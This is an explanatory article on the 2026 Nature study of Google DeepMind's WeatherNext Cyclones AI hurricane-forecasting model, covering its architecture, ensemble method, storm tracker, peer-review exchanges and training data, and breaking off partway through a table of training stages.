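# The 2026 Nature study of Google DeepMind's WeatherNext tropical cyclone forecasts

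## The study and the forecasting problem it addresses

WeatherNext Cyclones is an artificial intelligence (AI) model from Google DeepMind and Google Research that forecasts tropical cyclones, the storms known as hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. It uses the current state of the global atmosphere to predict where a storm will go, how strong it will become and how far its damaging winds will reach. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* on 6 August 2026, describes the model and compares it with the leading forecasting systems. The main finding, according to Google DeepMind's own account, *WeatherNext* (2026), is that the model's three-day forecasts are about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

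The study has 32 authors. Twenty-three did the work at Google DeepMind or Google Research. Four work at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami, which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. One of those four also belongs to the Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA) at Colorado State University. Three more authors come from CIRA and two from the UK Met Office, Britain's national weather service. Among these outside authors, John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez wrote the NHC verification report whose scoring procedure the study follows, and Mark DeMaria of CIRA led a 2024 evaluation that found AI weather models poor at forecasting storm strength. Their involvement counts in favour of the study's methods. But it also means that the NHC, whose forecasters used the model in 2025, contributed to the paper that assesses it, so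 tests by people outside the study deserve particular attention.

### What forecasters have to predict

The National Hurricane Center's *Glossary of NHC Terms* defines a tropical cyclone as a warm-core weather system that forms over tropical or subtropical water, with organised thunderstorms and winds that circle a well-defined centre. It is powered by heat, which it draws from the warm sea and releases into the cold air many kilometres up. Ferran Alet, the study's first author, told Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, that warm, moist air rises, the pressure beneath it falls, more air flows in to replace it, and the Earth's rotation makes the circulation spin. A mature storm has a fairly calm eye at its centre, surrounded by a ring of tall cloud called the eyewall. The strongest winds usually blow at the eyewall's inner edge. According to Google DeepMind, tropical cyclones have killed more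 than 700,000 people and cost 1.4 trillion dollars over the past 50 years.

A storm's track is the path of its centre. Track error is the distance between the centre's forecast and actual positions at a given lead time, which is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes.

Intensity means the maximum sustained surface wind. Under the US convention this is the highest one-minute average, 10 metres above the ground, anywhere in the storm. The unit is the knot, 1.852 km/h. The averaging period matters because some other agencies average over ten minutes, which smooths out short peaks and so yields a lower number for the same storm. Intensity alone decides a storm's class, and for hurricanes the National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* divides the range into five categories:

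| Class | Maximum sustained wind (knots) | km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tropical depression | up to 33 | up to 62 |
| Tropical storm | 34–63 | 63–118 |
| Category 1 hurricane | 64–82 | 119–153 |
| Category 2 hurricane | 83–95 | 154–177 |
| Category 3 hurricane | 96–112 | 178–208 |
| Category 4 hurricane | 113–136 | 209–251 |
| Category 5 hurricane | 137 or more | 252 or more |

The scale does not account for flooding from rain, tornadoes or storm surge (the rise in sea level as a storm pushes water ashore), and hurricanes of every category can cause all three.

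Two storms of the same category can also differ greatly in size. Forecasters describe size by wind radii, which measure how far winds of at least 34, 50 and 64 knots reach from the centre in each of four quadrants, twelve numbers in all. Preparation becomes difficult once winds reach tropical-storm force (34 knots), so the National Hurricane Center issues a hurricane warning 36 hours before it expects those winds to begin, and a hurricane watch 48 hours before. When those winds arrive depends on both the storm's track and its 34-knot radius. If a storm approaches a town head-on at 10 knots, an error of 60 nautical miles in the radius makes the forecast arrival time wrong by six hours, even if the forecast track is perfect.

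Rapid intensification is a rise in intensity of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. It can take a storm from 70 knots (Category 1) to 100 knots (Category 3) in a day, which is shorter than the warning period.

### From observations to a forecast

Until AI models arrived, the main tool for tropical cyclone forecasting was the physics-based model, also called numerical weather prediction. These forecasts start with observations from satellites, aircraft, balloons, ships and ground stations. The observations contain errors and cover the atmosphere unevenly, with large gaps over the tropical oceans. A procedure called data assimilation therefore combines them with a short forecast from the previous run, using the forecast to fill the gaps and the observations to correct the forecast. The result, called the analysis, is a best estimate of the atmosphere's state at one moment, with a value for every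 point of a grid.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, produces a global analysis on a grid of about 9 km, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. For real-time forecasts, it uses the observations that have arrived from the three hours before and after the analysis's nominal time. A supercomputer then works forward from the analysis in short time steps, solving the equations of fluid motion, heat and moisture for each grid box. Each box has only one value for each quantity, so the calculation represents anything smaller, such as a single thunderstorm on a coarse grid, with approximate formulas whose settings the modellers tune.

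One such run can be misleading because the atmosphere is chaotic. *Ensemble Forecasts* (Lang, 2024) explains that small errors can grow until they have a major impact, and that nobody can measure the starting state perfectly. ECMWF therefore runs its model 51 times, once from the analysis itself and 50 times from slightly altered starting states. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* explains that it also varies the model slightly from run to run to allow for approximations in the formulas. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member.

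Forecasters use the share of ensemble members that predict hurricane-force winds in a town to estimate the probability of those winds there. They also use the average of the members, called the ensemble mean, as a single best forecast. The mean tends to have a smaller error than an individual run because some members fall left of the true track and others right, so averaging cancels part of their errors.

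### The difficulty of scale

Large currents in the surrounding atmosphere steer a cyclone, and those currents depend on weather thousands of kilometres away, so forecasting a track several days ahead requires a global model. Intensity depends much more on conditions in and around the eyewall, where heat, moisture and wind change sharply over a few kilometres. A physics-based model can simulate those changes only on a very fine grid.

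The authors' first manuscript presented this as a trade-off between the two scales. In the peer review file of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, one referee objected that a forecast needs both scales at once, and that the real trade-off is between resolution on one side and ensemble size and computing demands on the other. The authors agreed and rewrote the passage. Rough arithmetic supports the referee's point. Refining a grid from 9 km to 2 km over the same area multiplies the number of grid columns by about 20. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, by a factor of about 4.5, so the computation for each ensemble member grows about 90-fold. A weather service with a fixed computer budget can run such a grid only over a small area and for very few runs.

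The study's main baselines are two physics-based systems that represent opposite sides of this choice. ENS, the ECMWF ensemble, covers the globe at a resolution of about 9 km and forecasts up to 15 days ahead. The other is the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's (NOAA) Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS). The study uses the HAFS-A version, which has a regional domain with a 6 km grid, containing a 2 km nest that moves with the storm. It produces a single forecast reaching about five and a half days ahead. Within the nest, HAFS assimilates observations, including data from aircraft radar and dropsondes (instruments that aircraft release into the storm). Elsewhere in the domain, it uses the US global model's analysis (NOAA, 2023).

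The study's test storms date from 2023 and 2024, but ENS and HAFS took the form described here only partway through 2023. ECMWF refined the ENS grid from 0.2 to 0.1 degrees on 27 June 2023, and HAFS entered service the same day, according to NOAA's *Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program*. Alet and colleagues note that about three quarters of the test cyclones worldwide, and almost all of those in the North Atlantic and eastern North Pacific, came after the ENS upgrade.

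HAFS was the best available system for forecasting intensity and wind radii, but its track forecasts are less accurate than those of the global ensembles. Another referee found this puzzling because a model that follows the storm through a wide domain ought to capture the steering currents as well as the core. After discussing the matter with NHC forecasters, the authors gave three reasons in the peer review file. Interactions between the coarse and fine grids can make the regional model lose part of the large-scale pattern that steers the storm. Its developers tuned some of its approximate formulas mainly for intensity. HAFS also makes only a single forecast, so it doesn't benefit from averaging, and its high resolution means an ensemble would take too much computing power. The authors did not quantify these effects. The lack of averaging would put any single forecast at a disadvantage in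 such a comparison, however good its physics, so the gap in track error overstates how badly HAFS represents the steering.

Track forecasts have gained roughly a day of lead time per decade. In the interview with Hunt, Alet attributed this to better models, more satellites and more computing power. Alet and colleagues checked the rate for ENS by comparing 2005–2014 with 2015–2024. In the later decade, the ensemble mean's average error took about 22 hours longer to reach 300 km.

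The NHC's official intensity forecasts for the Atlantic hardly improved between 1970 and 2010. Then a national programme, the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project, invested heavily in HWRF, the high-resolution regional model that preceded HAFS. In 2019–2024, HWRF could forecast intensity about 31 hours further ahead than in 2009–2014 with the same average error of 15 knots. Physics-based models could therefore improve intensity forecasts, but the progress came late and from specialised regional models.

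### Good tracks, weak storms

AI weather models were developed for global forecasting and then applied to cyclones. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind researchers published in *Science* in 2023, predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the two most recent ones, then feeds its prediction back in to predict further ahead. It learns how one state follows another from decades of past analyses, without being programmed with the equations of motion. GraphCast makes a single forecast, while its successor GenCast, published in *Nature* in 2025, makes an ensemble. GenCast is a diffusion model. At each step, it starts with random noise and refines it into a plausible next state of the atmosphere in about 40 passes through the network, so different noise produces a different member of the ensemble.

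Both models forecast tracks well, and in their replies to the referees the authors described GenCast and ENS as among the most skilful systems for track. A grid of about 28 km suits this task because it is fine enough to represent steering currents and to show a cyclone's centre as a dip in pressure.

The AI models learned mainly from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which is too coarse to capture a tropical cyclone's peak winds. Its native grid spacing is about 31 km, so the narrow band of violent wind at the eyewall blends with the weaker wind around it, and the highest value on the grid falls well short of the storm's true maximum. A network trained to reproduce these data learns to produce storms that are too weak. The usual tracking software then reads the strongest wind off the forecast map and passes the error on. Even a forecast that matched the later analysis at every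 grid point would understate the intensity of a major hurricane, so a better network with the same training data and tracker would not have solved the problem.

Alet and colleagues note that DeMaria's 2024 evaluation found very low skill in global models' intensity forecasts, partly for this reason. In the summer of 2026, three days before the *Nature* paper appeared, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) still described a persistent tendency of AI models to underestimate storm strength, alongside remarkable progress on tracks, in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*.

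The missing peak winds are recorded in best tracks, which list a storm's position, intensity and size at six-hour intervals. The responsible agency produces a best track after the storm has ended by reviewing all the available data, so the values can differ from those forecasters announced at the time. The International Best Track Archive for Climate Stewardship (IBTrACS) collects best tracks from agencies around the world. The study uses it both as a source of storm data for training and as the "truth" for scoring forecasts. To avoid mixing one-minute and ten-minute winds, Alet and colleagues score the model against the US entries, which the NHC and the US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center supply for all oceans.

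A best track is still an estimate, and its quality varies. The authors accept that the data are best in the North Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. A referee pointed out that even in the Atlantic, the NHC began post-season checks of one measure of storm size, the distance from the centre to the strongest winds, only in 2021. The archive is also small by machine learning standards, with fewer than 5,000 storms, while the gridded weather data run to terabytes.

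## How the model makes a forecast, followed through Hurricane Milton in October 2024

The study illustrates its method with a forecast of Hurricane Milton, which was crossing the Gulf of Mexico towards Florida in early October 2024. The forecast starts at 00:00 UTC on 7 October and runs for 15 days in six-hour steps. A referee in the *Peer Review File* put the forecast landfall at about 66 hours after the start, which would be the eleventh step.

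The illustration shows how the model makes a forecast, using a single ensemble member that the authors picked for display. It is not evidence of accuracy on real storms, which the tests on hundreds of cases measure. The referee asked the authors to show the ensemble mean instead, since it is usually more accurate, and to draw Milton's actual path next to the forecast. They declined both requests, replying that the figure was meant to show the sequence of operations and that averaging many forecasts gives a smoothed state that the network itself never produces.

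### The starting state

The model takes in two descriptions of the global atmosphere, six hours apart. For Milton, these are ECMWF's analyses for 18:00 UTC on 6 October and 00:00 UTC on 7 October. The two analyses give the network the recent trend, such as falling pressure, as well as the current state. Each is a global grid of points 0.25 degrees apart, or about 28 km at the equator. Its 721 rows and 1,440 columns contain a little over a million points.

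The supplementary information to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* lists what goes in and what comes out:

| Group | Variables | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atmosphere, at 13 pressure levels | Temperature, humidity, west–east wind, south–north wind, vertical motion, geopotential (in effect, the height of the pressure level) | Input and output |
| Surface | Air temperature at 2 m, two wind components at 10 m, sea-level pressure, sea surface temperature | Input and output |
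| Surface | Precipitation over six hours | Output only |
| Fixed geography | Height of the land, land or sea, latitude, longitude | Input only |
| Clock | Local time of day, time of year | Input only |
| Cyclone | Existence and position, maximum wind, central pressure, radius of maximum winds, 12 wind radii | Output only |

The pressure levels run from 1,000 hectopascals, near the ground, to 50 hectopascals, about 20 km up. The inputs don't include precipitation because ECMWF's forecast adds it up from the moment the forecast starts, so the initial total is always zero.

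Milton appears in the model's inputs only as a pattern in the gridded weather, with a dip in pressure, a core of warm air aloft and a ring of wind much weaker than the real one. The inputs have no separate entry for the hurricane's observed position or maximum wind.

### One step of six hours

The network first transfers this information from the grid to a coarser mesh. The mesh covers the globe almost evenly, unlike a latitude–longitude grid, whose columns crowd together near the poles. It starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and each of six refinements splits every triangle into four. The result has 40,962 nodes, according to *WeatherNext Cyclones*, kashif's documentation for an unofficial port of the released model to a common software library. By a rough calculation, neighbouring nodes are about 120 km apart. There are about 25 grid points for each node, and a hurricane's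 entire eyewall can fit between two nodes.

Each node holds 768 numbers, which pass through 24 layers of a transformer, the type of network also used in large language models. In every layer, a node can use information from all the nodes within 32 links of it, or nearly 4,000 km. The forecast near Milton's centre can therefore depend on pressure systems over much of North America and the Atlantic, which produce the winds that steer the storm. A final stage transfers the results back to the grid. For the weather, the network outputs a change, which the software adds to the latest state.

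The first step of the Milton forecast gives the weather at 06:00 UTC on 7 October. At each grid point, the model predicts six atmospheric variables at 13 levels and six surface variables. This makes 84 values per grid point and about 87 million in all.

The same pass through the network produces 16 cyclone maps on the same grid, by kashif's count. One shows where cyclones exist, with a smooth bump that peaks at the centre of each storm the network predicts. In the training data, the peak is exactly 1. The other 15 maps show the properties a cyclone would have if its centre were at each grid point. One of them, for example, gives its maximum wind. Over most of the globe these values have no use, because the existence map shows no cyclone there.

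The published picture of Milton shows a continuous wind field around the storm. A referee asked how the model constructs this field, since many different wind fields are compatible with the same few radii. The authors replied that the model predicts the 12 radii but not the wind field, which they drew for the reader.

This arrangement works around the weak winds that limited earlier AI models. WeatherNext Cyclones infers the maximum wind from the whole pattern of temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, rather than taking the strongest wind on the forecast map. It learned from storm records what intensity usually goes with such a pattern. Suppose the grid shows a peak wind of 70 knots at the centre of a deep, compact low with a very warm core. If most past storms that looked like this on the grid really had winds near 130 knots, the network can output 130 without simulating the eyewall.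 Google DeepMind calls it "an open research question" why the coarse pattern contains enough information for accurate intensity forecasts.

kashif ran a first step from the Milton start, 00:00 UTC on 7 October 2024, and compared the output with ECMWF's analysis for six hours later. The global error in sea-level pressure was 0.47 hectopascals, against 2.6 for the assumption that nothing changes. For the west–east surface wind it was 0.9 metres per second, against 2.3. These figures confirm that the port works, which is all that kashif wanted from them. They would be poor evidence of forecasting skill, because the version in this test had learned from data up to the end of 2024, and so from that very day.

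### Sixty steps

To forecast conditions at 12:00 UTC, the model drops the older of its two input states, adds its own forecast for 06:00, and runs again. This second step starts from one analysis and one forecast, and every later step starts from two forecasts. The sixtieth step ends at 00:00 UTC on 22 October.

Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, described this procedure for an earlier version of the model that forecast only the weather. Write X₀ and X₋₁ for the two analyses, Xₜ for the weather at step t, and Cₜ for the cyclone values at that step. With cyclones included, the probability of an entire 15-day forecast is then a product of 60 factors:

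p(X₁, C₁, …, X₆₀, C₆₀ | X₋₁, X₀) = ∏ₜ₌₁…₆₀ p(Xₜ, Cₜ | Xₜ₋₂, Xₜ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of the next weather state and its cyclone values, given the two preceding weather states. The network draws a sample from one factor at a time. Sixty successive draws make one ensemble member, and a new series of draws from the same start makes another.

C appears only to the left of the bar on the right-hand side of the equation because the network outputs cyclone values at each step but never uses them as inputs to the next. If it predicts winds of 140 knots for Milton at one step, it calculates the intensity at the following step from the weather, without using that number. In kashif's port, the function that prepares the inputs for the next step discards the cyclone maps and the precipitation.

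A referee worried that this design could make a storm's properties jump from one step to the next. The researchers gave two reasons for it. Their results suggested that the two weather states already contain enough information about the storm. Also, a network that took in earlier cyclone values would have to start each real forecast from real-time estimates, whose errors differ from those of the corrected records used in training.

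The study's evidence for continuity is indirect. Erratic intensities would have produced many false alarms of rapid intensification, and erratic positions would have widened the areas forecast to have strong winds. The researchers saw neither effect, and they wrote that forecasters had not reported discontinuities since the model went live. However, according to the supplementary information, an upgrade in September 2025 addressed "tracker jumps", so at least the step that turns maps into tracks did have a continuity problem.

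### From maps to a storm path

A separate program, the tracker, does that step. It begins with storms that already exist. It takes their starting positions from IBTrACS in tests on past seasons and from TCVitals, a real-time record of active storms, in live use.

For Milton, the tracker starts from the observed centre at 00:00 UTC on 7 October and searches the 06:00 existence map for a nearby bump. It rejects any candidate whose existence value is below 0.3. Enough of the map's total must also lie near the candidate position, which ensures that the track follows an actual bump. If the map has a bump with a peak of 0.9 about 80 km from the last position and a faint one of 0.2 farther away, only the first qualifies, and it becomes the next point on the track. The tracker then repeats the search on the 12:00 map.

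The authors chose the value 0.3 by judgement. When a referee asked for a test of how much the results depend on it, they replied only that the bumps in the training data peak at 1, so a threshold of 0.3 quickly eliminates weak candidates. The choice should matter little for a mature hurricane like Milton, whose bump ought to be well above the threshold, but it could matter more for storms that are forming or dying. The tracker can also start a new track where a bump appears without an existing storm. The study does not score the time and place of formation separately, because the authors consider the records of formation too noisy.

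After locating the storm's centre, the tracker takes the storm's properties from the other maps. The centre usually lies between grid points, so the tracker interpolates from the four surrounding ones. For example, the map of maximum wind might show 100 knots at the south-west corner of a grid cell, 104 at the south-east, 96 at the north-west and 100 at the north-east. If the centre is a quarter of the way east and halfway north, interpolation gives 101 knots on the southern side and 97 on the northern side, so the storm's intensity is 99 knots.

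An earlier version of the tracker, in live use from June to September 2025, took a weighted average over the whole bump instead. This harmed the wind radii in particular, because they depend on exactly where the centre is. Moving the centre 28 km east while the strong winds stay in place shortens the distances to their eastern edge and lengthens those to their western edge, so the average mixed values that belonged to different centres. An upgrade on 25 September 2025 replaced the average with interpolation and added a pruning step against the jumps. According to the supplementary information, the upgrade brought noticeable gains in intensity and very large ones in wind radii. The neural network was unchanged, so part of the system's skill comes from fairly simple software outside it.

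Milton's path is already present in the model's forecast weather fields, and the cyclone maps mainly supply its strength and size. TempestExtremes, a conventional tracker that looks for pressure minima and warm cores, had position errors close to those of the new tracker when run on those fields.

### The objection that the cyclone part is an add-on

The first manuscript used the phrase "paradigm shift" and gave the impression that a single model now handled a cyclone's core and the global circulation together. One referee objected that, because the link between them was one-way, the system was a global weather model with a "cyclone-aware diagnostic/downscaling module" attached. Downscaling means estimating fine detail from coarse data. In a fully coupled model, changes in the core would alter the large-scale flow, which would in turn affect the core. Here the inferred intensity doesn't affect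 anything later in the forecast. The referee also asked why one network should learn both tasks, when a good weather model followed by a separate cyclone module might do as well.

The authors conceded the main point, that the cyclone values do not influence the weather while a forecast is running. They dropped the wording that implied the model simulates a storm's core and now write that it infers the storm's properties. They defended using a single network, arguing that a separate cyclone module would have little to learn from because so few storms are on record, while a shared network can apply what it has learned from vast amounts of weather data. Training on the storm records may also improve how the network handles the weather around cyclones.

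The referee describes the mechanism correctly, but two points weaken the criticism. First, the forecast weather contains its own coarse version of Milton, which interacts with the surrounding flow from step to step, though the sharper intensity estimate does not influence the model. Second, a forecaster who needs Milton's wind speed three days ahead has no reason to care whether the number came from a diagnostic.

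The case for a single network is less secure. The study compares it with a weather model and a conventional tracker, a weak baseline for intensity for the reasons already given. It reports no comparison with the referee's alternative, a separately trained network that infers intensity from the finished weather forecast. The supplementary information calls the benefit to the weather forecast, measured by track error, "marginal".

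### How the ensemble members come to differ

The network would produce the same forecast every time if it were given the same two analyses and nothing else changed. To produce different ensemble members, the model uses a method its developers named the functional generative network. For each member and each step, the software draws 32 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These numbers slightly alter the network's internal settings, so each draw gives a slightly different function for computing the next weather state from the current one. Physics-based ensembles do something comparable when they vary the model from run to run.

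The random numbers enter through the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes the list of numbers h at a node, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the values in a workable range. It then multiplies the result by a scale a and adds an offset b. In an ordinary network, a and b are fixed after training. Here they depend on the random vector z:

output = a(z) × (h − mean) / (standard deviation) + b(z)

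All these conditional normalisation layers receive the same z, and within a layer a(z) and b(z) are the same everywhere on the globe, so the randomness is never applied to one location alone.

In an invented example, the central forecast of the steering wind at five neighbouring points, A to E, is 10, 12, 14, 12 and 10 knots, with standard deviations of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 knots. One way to make an ensemble member is to draw a single random number, multiply it by the standard deviation at each point, and add the result to the central forecast. The other is to draw a new random number for each point.

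| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central forecast | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Shared number, +1 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 13.4 |
| Shared number, −1 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 9.8 |
| Separate numbers: +1, −1, +0.5, −1.5, +1 | 11 | 10 | 15.5 | 9 | 11 | 11.3 |
| Separate numbers: −1, +0.5, +1, −1, +0.5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 10 | 10.5 | 11.9 |

With a shared number, each member is a plausible wind pattern, stronger or weaker as a whole, whereas separate numbers make the wind jump up and down between neighbouring points. Both methods give exactly the same spread at any single point, so checking one point at a time could not distinguish them. Over many draws, however, the average wind across the five points has a standard deviation of 1.8 knots with shared numbers and only about 0.9 with separate ones, because separate errors largely cancel. A hurricane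 moves with the wind averaged over a wide area, so an ensemble made with separate numbers would show Milton's possible tracks too close together.

The real network uses 32 random numbers instead of the one in this example, and its many layers turn them into patterns that vary with the weather of the day. Still, each step has only 32 independent ways to vary an output of 87 million numbers. Alet and colleagues suspect that this restriction explains why the members look realistic even though the training score is calculated separately for each location. With so few random numbers, the easiest way for the network to get the spread right everywhere may be to learn how the weather in different places varies together, though the mathematics doesn't guarantee this.

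The first referee raised the same point, asking for proof that the maps were realistic as wholes. In response, the authors compared the model with GenCast on averages and maxima over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across. WeatherNext Cyclones scored better in every comparison of averages and in 99% of the comparisons of maxima. Maps made with separate noise would tend to fail such a test, for the reason shown in the table.

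The 2025 preprint shows that the method also leaves faint honeycomb patterns, which match the network's mesh, in some fields, chiefly humidity high in the atmosphere. Alet and colleagues suggest that 32 numbers may be slightly too few, which would force neighbouring points to vary together more than they should. Other groups that put in random noise separately at each location had the opposite problem, fine-grained artefacts, and had to add filters or extra terms to the training score. Alet and colleagues do not rule out such methods.

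The forecasts also vary because the model uses four networks. Each has the same design and about 180 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but training began from different random values. Their predictions differ most where the training data constrain them least, so these differences reflect uncertainty about the model itself. The random vector represents uncertainty from small-scale processes and chaotic growth that no model on this grid could determine. Each member uses one network for all 60 steps but a new random vector at every step.

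For the standard ensemble, each of the four networks produces 16 members. The software keeps 50 of these 64 members, 13 from each of the first two networks and 12 from each of the other two. Alet and colleagues informally tried more than four networks and saw no significant gain, but they published no systematic test of the number. While developing the weather-only version, they had to replace one of the four networks because it produced a number of unstable forecasts.

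For Milton, the study used a 1,000-member ensemble to map the probability of dangerous winds. A referee noted that the area of possible tropical-storm-force winds covered all of Florida, while the area of possible hurricane-force winds was narrow.

### Running time

WeatherNext Cyclones needs only one pass through the network for each forecast step, because the random vector goes in at the start of the pass and a complete forecast state comes out at the end. GenCast needs about 40 passes per step to refine each state out of noise. A 15-day forecast takes GenCast 30 steps of 12 hours, or around 1,200 passes, compared with 60 for WeatherNext Cyclones. The new model uses a twentieth of the passes, but the developers measured it as eight times faster, because its network has about three times as many parameters and each pass takes more computation.

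A 15-day forecast takes just under a minute on one TPU v5p, a specialised Google chip, though the authors gave a figure of about two minutes in one reply to the referees. Members run independently, so 64 chips can produce the standard ensemble in roughly the time of a single forecast. On a conventional processor, kashif's test step took 96 seconds and needed around 50 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, all 60 steps of one member would take just over an hour and a half.

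These times cover only the forecast itself. The model still needs ECMWF's analysis, which takes a supercomputer and the global observing network to produce.

### What the starting analysis leaves out

All members of the Milton ensemble start from the same two analyses. WeatherNext Cyclones treats these analyses as exact, whereas ECMWF alters the starting state for nearly every run. In the first manuscript, the authors wrote that the model's random variation also covered uncertainty in the starting state. A referee could not see how it did, and the authors agreed and corrected the text.

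The network can probably compensate partly for this omission, on average. Training rewards an ensemble whose spread matches its actual errors, and some of those errors come from faulty analyses, so the network can learn to spread its members a little wider. In tests of the weather-only version on 2023 data, the spread closely matched the typical error at all lead times.

An average allowance cannot adapt to each case, because the model has no input for the quality of the analysis. On one day, aircraft may have just measured the winds around a hurricane; on another, the analysis may depend on a few satellite readings and place a weak storm's centre 50 km from its true position. If the two analyses look alike on the grid, the model gives both forecasts the same spread, although the second deserves much less confidence. This matters most in the first day or so, before the growth of small errors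 outweighs the difference in analysis quality, and for young storms far from land, where observations are sparse.

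## How the model was trained on weather and storm records together

The researchers trained the network behind the Milton forecast on historical gridded weather data, which covers the whole globe every six hours, and on best tracks, which give only a few numbers for each past storm. To train one network on both, they first had to convert the storm records to the same form as the weather data.

### The weather data

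Most of the training used ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. The researchers used data from 1979 to mid-January 2018 at six-hour intervals, or about 57,000 states of the atmosphere. At 87 million four-byte values per state, that is about 20 terabytes, consistent with Google DeepMind's figure of "nearly 20 terabytes" for the weather data. ECMWF produced all of ERA5 with a single version of its forecasting system, so the data doesn't contain inconsistencies from decades of model upgrades.

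ERA5 is not available in real time, so a live forecast has to start from ECMWF's operational analysis. The researchers therefore finished the training on operational analyses from 2016 onwards, to adapt the network to the data it uses in live forecasts. The two data sets differ slightly even for the same day. ERA5 draws on 12-hour windows of observations, twice as long as those of the operational analysis, and ECMWF keeps upgrading the operational system.

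The end date of the training data depends on which storms the model is tested on. For tests on the 2023 season, the data ran through the end of 2022, which left seven years of operational analyses, or about 10,000 states.

### Turning a table into maps

IBTrACS is a table with a row for each storm at each time. The researchers filled some gaps in the US entries by deduction. A storm with maximum winds of 45 knots has no 50-knot winds, so its 50-knot and 64-knot radii must be zero where the table has no values for them.

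The researchers also made a second wind variable from the records of the Chinese, Indian, Réunion and Australian agencies. For each agency, they fitted a straight line to convert its winds to the US scale, then averaged the converted values. According to the supplementary information to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the network was trained on this variable, but the study does not score it. This variable would make a seventeenth cyclone map, which kashif does not list among the released model's outputs.

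For every six-hour time step, the researchers then drew the table's rows onto the same 0.25-degree grid as the weather. The existence map marks each storm with a Gaussian kernel, a bump shaped like a bell curve, so that a small error in position gives a small error in the map. If each storm were marked at a single grid point instead, a forecast one point away from the truth would score as badly as one on the other side of the ocean.

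The other maps hold the storm's properties and have values only within 120 km of its centre. On the map of maximum wind, a 120-knot hurricane fills about 60 of a million grid points. The training score leaves out the remaining points, which are blank, so the network's output there doesn't affect the score.

Leaving the wind map blank where there is no storm works better than filling it with zeros, because the map then represents only a storm's strength, while the existence map covers the chance that a storm is there. Suppose the network's forecasts differ on whether a storm will be at a certain point, but any storm they place there has winds of 120 knots. If the wind map used zeros for "no storm", some of its forecasts for that point would have to be zero, and it would mix up the storm's strength with its chance of being there.

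In the peer review file of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, a referee asked for a test of the 120 km radius, which looked central to the results. The authors replied that a disc of this size covers several grid points and resembles the discs that ECMWF and the NHC use to verify wind probabilities. They also said it is small enough to keep storms apart, since no two in the record came within 240 km of each other, though in another reply they acknowledged rare overlaps when two storms circle one another. They did not try other values because each trial would require resource-intensive retraining. Instead, they offered two comparisons of trackers, neither of which varies the radius.

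The cyclone maps can contain blanks only because they are outputs. Sea surface temperature is an input, and it has blanks over land in ERA5, so the researchers had to fill them with the lowest sea temperature in a sample of the data. A diffusion model such as GenCast would need placeholders in the cyclone maps too, because during training it takes in a noisy copy of the correct answer and learns to clean it up. The one small disc without placeholders would then reveal the storm's location, and the network would learn to find storms by that disc, which does not exist in a real forecast. The researchers think a diffusion model could probably be made to work with enough tuning or design changes, but they don't report trying this.

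### The training score

Training adjusts the network to lower a score. The study uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a set of forecasts with the one outcome that occurred. For N forecasts x₁ to x_N and an observed value y, Alet and colleagues give the "fair" version in the 2025 preprint:

fCRPS = (1/N) Σₙ |xₙ − y| − 1/(2N(N − 1)) Σₙ Σₘ |xₙ − xₘ|

The first term is the average error of the forecasts, and the second is half the average difference between pairs of forecasts. If two ensemble members forecast winds of 100 and 120 knots for a storm, and the best track later lists 130, the errors are 30 and 10 knots, averaging 20. The members differ by 20 knots, half of which is 10, so the score is 20 − 10 = 10 knots. If the best track had listed 115 knots, the errors would have been 15 and 5, and the score 10 − 10 = 0.

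With two forecasts, the score equals the distance from the observed value to the nearer forecast, or zero if the observation lies between them. This does not favour extremely wide ensembles, even though forecasts of 0 and 300 knots would score zero for any storm, because the network cannot set the two values as a pair. Each is a separate random draw from the same distribution, and two draws from a very wide distribution often land on the same side of the observation.

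Take a weather pattern that leads to 100 knots half the time and 120 knots the other half. The average scores of four forecasting habits are:

| Where each of the two forecasts comes from | Average score (knots) |
| --- | --- |
| Always 110 | 10 |
| Always 120 | 10 |
| 100 or 120, with equal chance | 5 |
| 60 or 160, with equal chance | 25 |

In general, CRPS is lowest when the forecasts have the same distribution as the weather, so training on it yields an ensemble with a sensible spread as well as a good average.

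A referee asked why the researchers used only two forecasts in training when the finished model makes 50 or more. Two is the minimum, because the second term needs a pair, and it is enough, because the fair formula gives the right answer on average for any number of forecasts. More forecasts would make each adjustment less noisy without changing its average direction, but the researchers found it more useful to use the computing time for a greater variety of starting dates. The ordinary CRPS formula, which has N² in place of N(N − 1), would not have been suitable for training with two forecasts, because it subtracts only half as much for their difference and so favours ensembles that are too narrow.

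The total score is a weighted average over all variables, levels and grid points. Most weather variables keep their weights from GraphCast, but the researchers halved the weight on geopotential to limit overfitting (learning the training data too exactly) as the network grew. They gave cyclone existence, maximum wind and central pressure a weight of 10 to make up for how little of the globe storms occupy.

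### Six stages

The researchers trained the network in six stages, starting with a coarse grid and weather data alone. Each update adjusted the network's parameters using a batch of 64 examples.

| Stage | Weather data | Grid | Time step | Updates | Parts adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ERA5 | 1° | 12 hours | 400,000 | All but the cyclone output |
| 2 | ERA5 | 1° | 6 hours | 100,000 | All but the cyclone output |
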